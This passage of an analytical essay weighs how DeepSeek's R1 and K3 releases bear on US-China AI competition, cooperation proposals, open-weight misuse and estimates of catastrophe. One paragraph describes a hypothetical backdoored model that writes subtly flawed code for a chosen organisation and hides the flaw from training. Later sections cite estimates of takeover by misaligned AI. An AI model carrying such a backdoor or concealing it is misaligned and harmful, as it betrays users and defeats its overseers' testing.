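Amodei's two worlds may not be the only ones available. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* replies that nobody has to accept either an American or a Chinese AI dystopia, though its author would prefer the American one if forced to choose. The point is fair, but it leaves open what a government should do if every attempt at a third option fails.

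A more serious difficulty is that China would see the unipolar world coming. States have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and Rendall and colleagues describe several ways AI could prompt them to do so again. A government might fear that its rival's AI could find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Even an unfounded fear could make it quicker to strike first in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might believe they would win. And much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, over which the two countries might fight anyway.

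Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to expect peace. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over work that looks harmless. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a very advanced AI. For these reasons, a preventive war is unlikely while the lead is a few months in ordinary language models. The same reasons apply less strongly to the lead Amodei hopes for, which would be large, lasting and obvious to Beijing.

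Amodei could answer that export controls slow China down without requiring American companies to hurry, so the lead they create can also be used for safety work. But any delay for safety work shortens the military lead. If the United States is eight months ahead and delays for six months to make its AI safe, it ends up with a military lead of about two months. With the two-year lead in Amodei's own example, it could delay for six months and still be a year and a half ahead. So if a rival's release suggests that the lead is short, the country has to choose between safety and military advantage, which it could have avoided with a longer lead.

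Rendall and colleagues also argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American efforts to win, which Amodei favors, could start such a race. Chinese leaders have said they want faster and more self-reliant AI development, which is some evidence against this argument, although a country can want better AI without wanting to build superintelligence first.

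### Parity as a reason to cooperate

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, drew the opposite conclusion from R1 six weeks after its release. They ask the reader to imagine a ten-mile race whose winner gets $50 million and whose loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent with all ten miles to go, might sensibly run. If both start level, and they can agree to cancel the race, they should cancel it. Applied to AI, the reasoning goes:

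1. The winner of the AI race may dominate the loser permanently.
2. For each country, being dominated is much worse than dominating is good.
3. If the two countries are level, each has a serious chance of losing.
4. They can agree to develop AI together, which avoids both outcomes and keeps most of the economic benefits.

Goldstein and Salib argue that if R1 did show that the two countries were level, it was a reason to race less. They do not claim that R1 proved this, and they point out that OpenAI had already announced o3 and that DeepSeek might have copied American models.

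Invented values make the logic easier to check. Say a country values victory at 1, defeat at −10 and a cancelled race at 0. If its chance of winning is p, racing is worth:

p − 10 × (1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above 91%. A country that is 95% sure of winning gets 0.45 from the race and should run it. If a surprise release lowers its confidence to 80%, the race is worth −1.2 and it should prefer to cancel. Its rival, with only a 20% chance of winning, will agree. With these values, both countries prefer to cancel whenever the leader's chance of winning is below 91%, even if they aren't exactly level.

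This result depends mainly on the second premise, that defeat is ten times as bad as victory is good. If defeat were only as bad as victory is good (−1 instead of −10), the country with the better chance would want to race however small its advantage. A shared danger strengthens the case for stopping. Suppose racing also carries a 10% risk of losing control of AI, which is as bad for each country as defeat. With defeat at −10, even a country certain to beat its rival would have an expected payoff of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 from racing.

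A critic can accept all of this and still recommend racing, because a country usually cannot cancel a race alone. If it stops and its rival continues, it is likely to lose, which is worth close to −10, whereas racing at even odds is worth −4.5. Without an agreement, then, racing is the better choice under the same payoffs that favour cancelling. Roussel and colleagues' model gave a similar result for two nearly level states. Goldstein and Salib show that both countries would gain by stopping together, but that does not mean either will stop.

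They can reply that parity also makes an imperfect agreement more attractive. Suppose a rival that secretly breaks the agreement always wins the race. A country with even odds of winning should then accept a deal unless the chance of betrayal is above 45%. For a country with an 80% chance of winning, that threshold is 12%. A leader with a smaller lead therefore needs less trust in its rival before it signs.

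Goldstein and Salib themselves consider another objection, that the race may have *momentum*, with each further step ahead worth more than the one before. AI that is 5% better might win a country an extra 5% of world output, while AI that is 10% better might win it 20%. They answer that momentum gives a country that is already ahead a reason to race, but the next step is worth least when two countries are level. They add that each country can match the other's investment.

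This answer is only partly convincing. A country that plans ahead would value the first small step because it leads to the larger gains, just as a company may pay heavily to enter a market where it will lose money for years. The answer is stronger if the rival can match every step, and Chinese companies' record of following American models within months suggests that they often can.

The agreement Goldstein and Salib propose would create a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, and the two countries would share control and tax revenue equally. If the laboratory stayed at the frontier, neither country would gain a sudden advantage, so neither would have a reason to attack before the other pulled ahead. The argument is mainly about war, although less haste would also reduce the danger of losing control of AI. Their precedent for verification is New START, the treaty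 under which the United States and Russia limited their nuclear arsenals and inspected each other's. The inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib take the breakdown as a reason to reduce tensions over Taiwan, but it also shows that an unrelated conflict can quickly end this kind of cooperation.

R1 makes verification look harder, because DeepSeek surprised Washington with a model trained on about 2,000 chips. Goldstein and Salib respond that a company that could build R1 with a small cluster could build something far better with a huge one, so the strongest AI will still need large, visible sites. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger data centre gives this some support, though its range was about fourfold. An estimate that rough could be enough to detect a huge secret project, but not to check that two countries are level.

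Diplomacy has so far produced much less than a joint laboratory. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. That same week, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

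The agreement on military decisions addresses one of the dangers that Rendall and colleagues describe, which is that governments might hand decisions about nuclear weapons to machines. They note that the Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system, called "dead hand", and that automation may appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. If so, a smaller American lead could reduce the risk of an accidental war.

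None of these agreements slows development. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes strong joint action very difficult. The summits are evidence that the two governments can agree on something after a year in which the lead looked small, but only weak evidence that the small lead was the reason, because incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic that summer had also made the danger harder to ignore.

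### Open weights, attackers and defenders

R1 and K3 were open-weight models, so they affected the risk of misuse in a way that a private Chinese model would not. If open-weight models trail the best private ones by only a few months, criminals and terrorists get each new ability a few months after it first appears. A smaller lead therefore gives the rest of the world less time to prepare.

During that interval, the company that owns a dangerous model can let defenders use it first, for example to find and repair flaws in widely used software. Suppose they repair half of the remaining flaws every three months. With a lag of eight months, 16% of the flaws are left when a public model can find them. With a lag of five and a half months, 28% are left. (These lags are the midpoints of UK AISI's estimates for hacking in 2025 and 2026.)

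Defenders can also download open-weight models. A hospital or small software project that cannot afford or get access to the best private model may be able to run a public one on its own computers. So the effect of a release on misuse depends on whether defenders can act on what they learn as fast as attackers can. Software companies can write and distribute a fix within days, though many users install it late. Vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute, so a public model that could help someone make a new pathogen would be harder to defend against. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that AI will favour attackers for similar reasons.

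For now, limited ability reduces the danger from the best Chinese open models more than their safeguards do. K3 attempted the cyberattacks that testers set it but was much worse at them than the best American models. A later, more capable model with the same safeguards would be much more dangerous, so how far Chinese models lag in hacking or biology is a better guide to this risk than K3's place on a web design leaderboard.

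The makers of a public model could also misuse it themselves. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* warned soon after R1's release about hidden "backdoors". A developer could train a model to write secure code for most users but insert subtle flaws for a particular organisation. Testers might not find the backdoor, and attempts to train it away can teach the model to hide it better. The article does not identify a backdoor in R1. This risk depends less on the size of the American lead than on how many important systems run on Chinese models. Governments can reduce the risk by keeping those models out of critical infrastructure, as the article recommends, without restricting anyone else's use.

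Openness could also reduce the danger of losing control. In Gan's model, if every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead of the others, and each would be fully exposed to the danger its own research increased. Companies would then have no reason to race, so they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together, lowering the risk from 75% to 6%.

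DeepSeek's release falls well short of full openness. DeepSeek published R1's method, but its American competitors kept most of their own research private and could still use that research to get ahead. Gan adds that publication usually comes late and that findings also reach foreign rivals, which his model leaves out. The model doesn't cover misuse either. Full openness might therefore make AI companies more careful while also helping terrorists, and a person's view of open weights will depend on which effect they think matters more.

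### Completing the worked update

The analyst who had to judge the American lead in autumn 2024 can now estimate the risk of catastrophe by assigning an invented risk to each possible lead. Like those who see a lead as time to work on safety, she thinks a shorter one is more dangerous. She puts the risk at 8% if the lead is over 12 months, 10% if it is 6 to 12 months, and 13% if it is under 6 months.

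Before the release, she gave these leads probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15%. Her overall risk was therefore:

0.50 × 8% + 0.35 × 10% + 0.15 × 13% = 9.45%, or about 9.5%

The release changed the three probabilities to 21.7%, 45.7% and 32.6%, which gives:

0.217 × 8% + 0.457 × 10% + 0.326 × 13% = 10.5%

The analyst's colleague accepts the same three risks but thinks the release was in line with the trend. A third person agrees with the analyst about the lead and how surprising the release was, but is persuaded by Goldstein and Salib and worries that a large lead would provoke a war. He therefore reverses the risks, assigning 13% to the longest lead and 8% to the shortest.

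| Person | Before | After a release | After no release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst: short leads are more dangerous | 9.5% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Colleague: same risks, release on trend | 9.5% | 9.6% | 9.3% |
| Third person: long leads are more dangerous | 11.2% | 10.0% | 11.6% |

All three are consistent with conservation of expected evidence. The analyst gave the release a 23% chance, and 0.23 × 10.5% + 0.77 × 9.1% comes to 9.45% when calculated from the unrounded figures.

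The analyst and her colleague disagree about how surprising the release was, and they could make progress by studying training costs and earlier Chinese models. The analyst and the third person agree on that, but the same news makes her more worried and him less. More releases will not settle their argument, because each one would push their estimates in opposite directions. They would need evidence about how leads affect behaviour, such as whether companies with a comfortable lead really delay their models, or whether governments become more willing to negotiate when neither is ahead.

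Their totals can also hide the disagreement. The totals were 1.8 percentage points apart before the release and half a point apart afterwards, so someone who asked only for those numbers would think that R1 had brought the two together. They would still disagree about a longer American lead, which she would want and he would fear.

Someone who finds the two views about equally plausible should barely change their estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Averaging the two sets of risks gives 10.5%, 10% and 10.5%, and the total is 10.3% both before and after the release. This seems reasonable for people who find the time-for-safety argument and the danger of war about equally serious, and they can still think R1 was important.

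The release more than halved the probability the analyst gave to a long lead, but it raised her estimate of catastrophe by only about one percentage point. Even proof that the lead was under six months would raise that estimate only to 13%, because she thinks most of the risk does not depend on the lead. A much larger change would be justified only if she thought the risk depended far more strongly on the length of the lead.

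So far, she has treated the release only as evidence about the lead. If it also caused companies to race harder, she should add that effect. If the harder racing raised the risk by one percentage point whatever the true lead was, her estimate after the release would be 11.5%. Her estimate beforehand should also have been slightly higher, at 9.7%, because she knew there was a 23% chance of such a release.

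### Surveys of catastrophe estimates

The invented risks of 8% to 13% are close to some real estimates. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%. In September 2026, according to ABC News, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI would "kill all humans" within ten years at 10%. Other estimates are much higher. In 2022 Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave 75% for a scenario with a rapid takeoff and almost no effort on safety.

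These figures do not show whether R1 or K3 changed anyone's estimate. Different people gave them in different years, in response to questions about different disasters and deadlines. One of the largest surveys, which Rendall and colleagues cite, covered 2,778 experts in 2023, more than a year before R1. If a later survey found a higher median, the cause could be new respondents, a reworded question or other AI news in between.

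A useful test would be to ask the same people the same question shortly before and after a release. The change may be only one percentage point, like the analyst's. A panel of 100 could just about detect that if people's answers typically moved up or down by about 5 points for unrelated reasons. Surveying one group before the release and a different group after it would require many more people, because estimates differ so widely from person to person. If estimates within each group had a standard deviation of 15 points, each group would need about 1,800 people for the same precision.

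Forecasters would also have to report how long they thought the lead was, and how much risk they saw with a long lead and with a short one. Otherwise an unchanged average would be ambiguous. In a panel split equally between people like the analyst and people like the third person, half of the estimates would rise by 1.1 points and half would fall by 1.2, so the average would hardly move even though everyone had changed their estimate.
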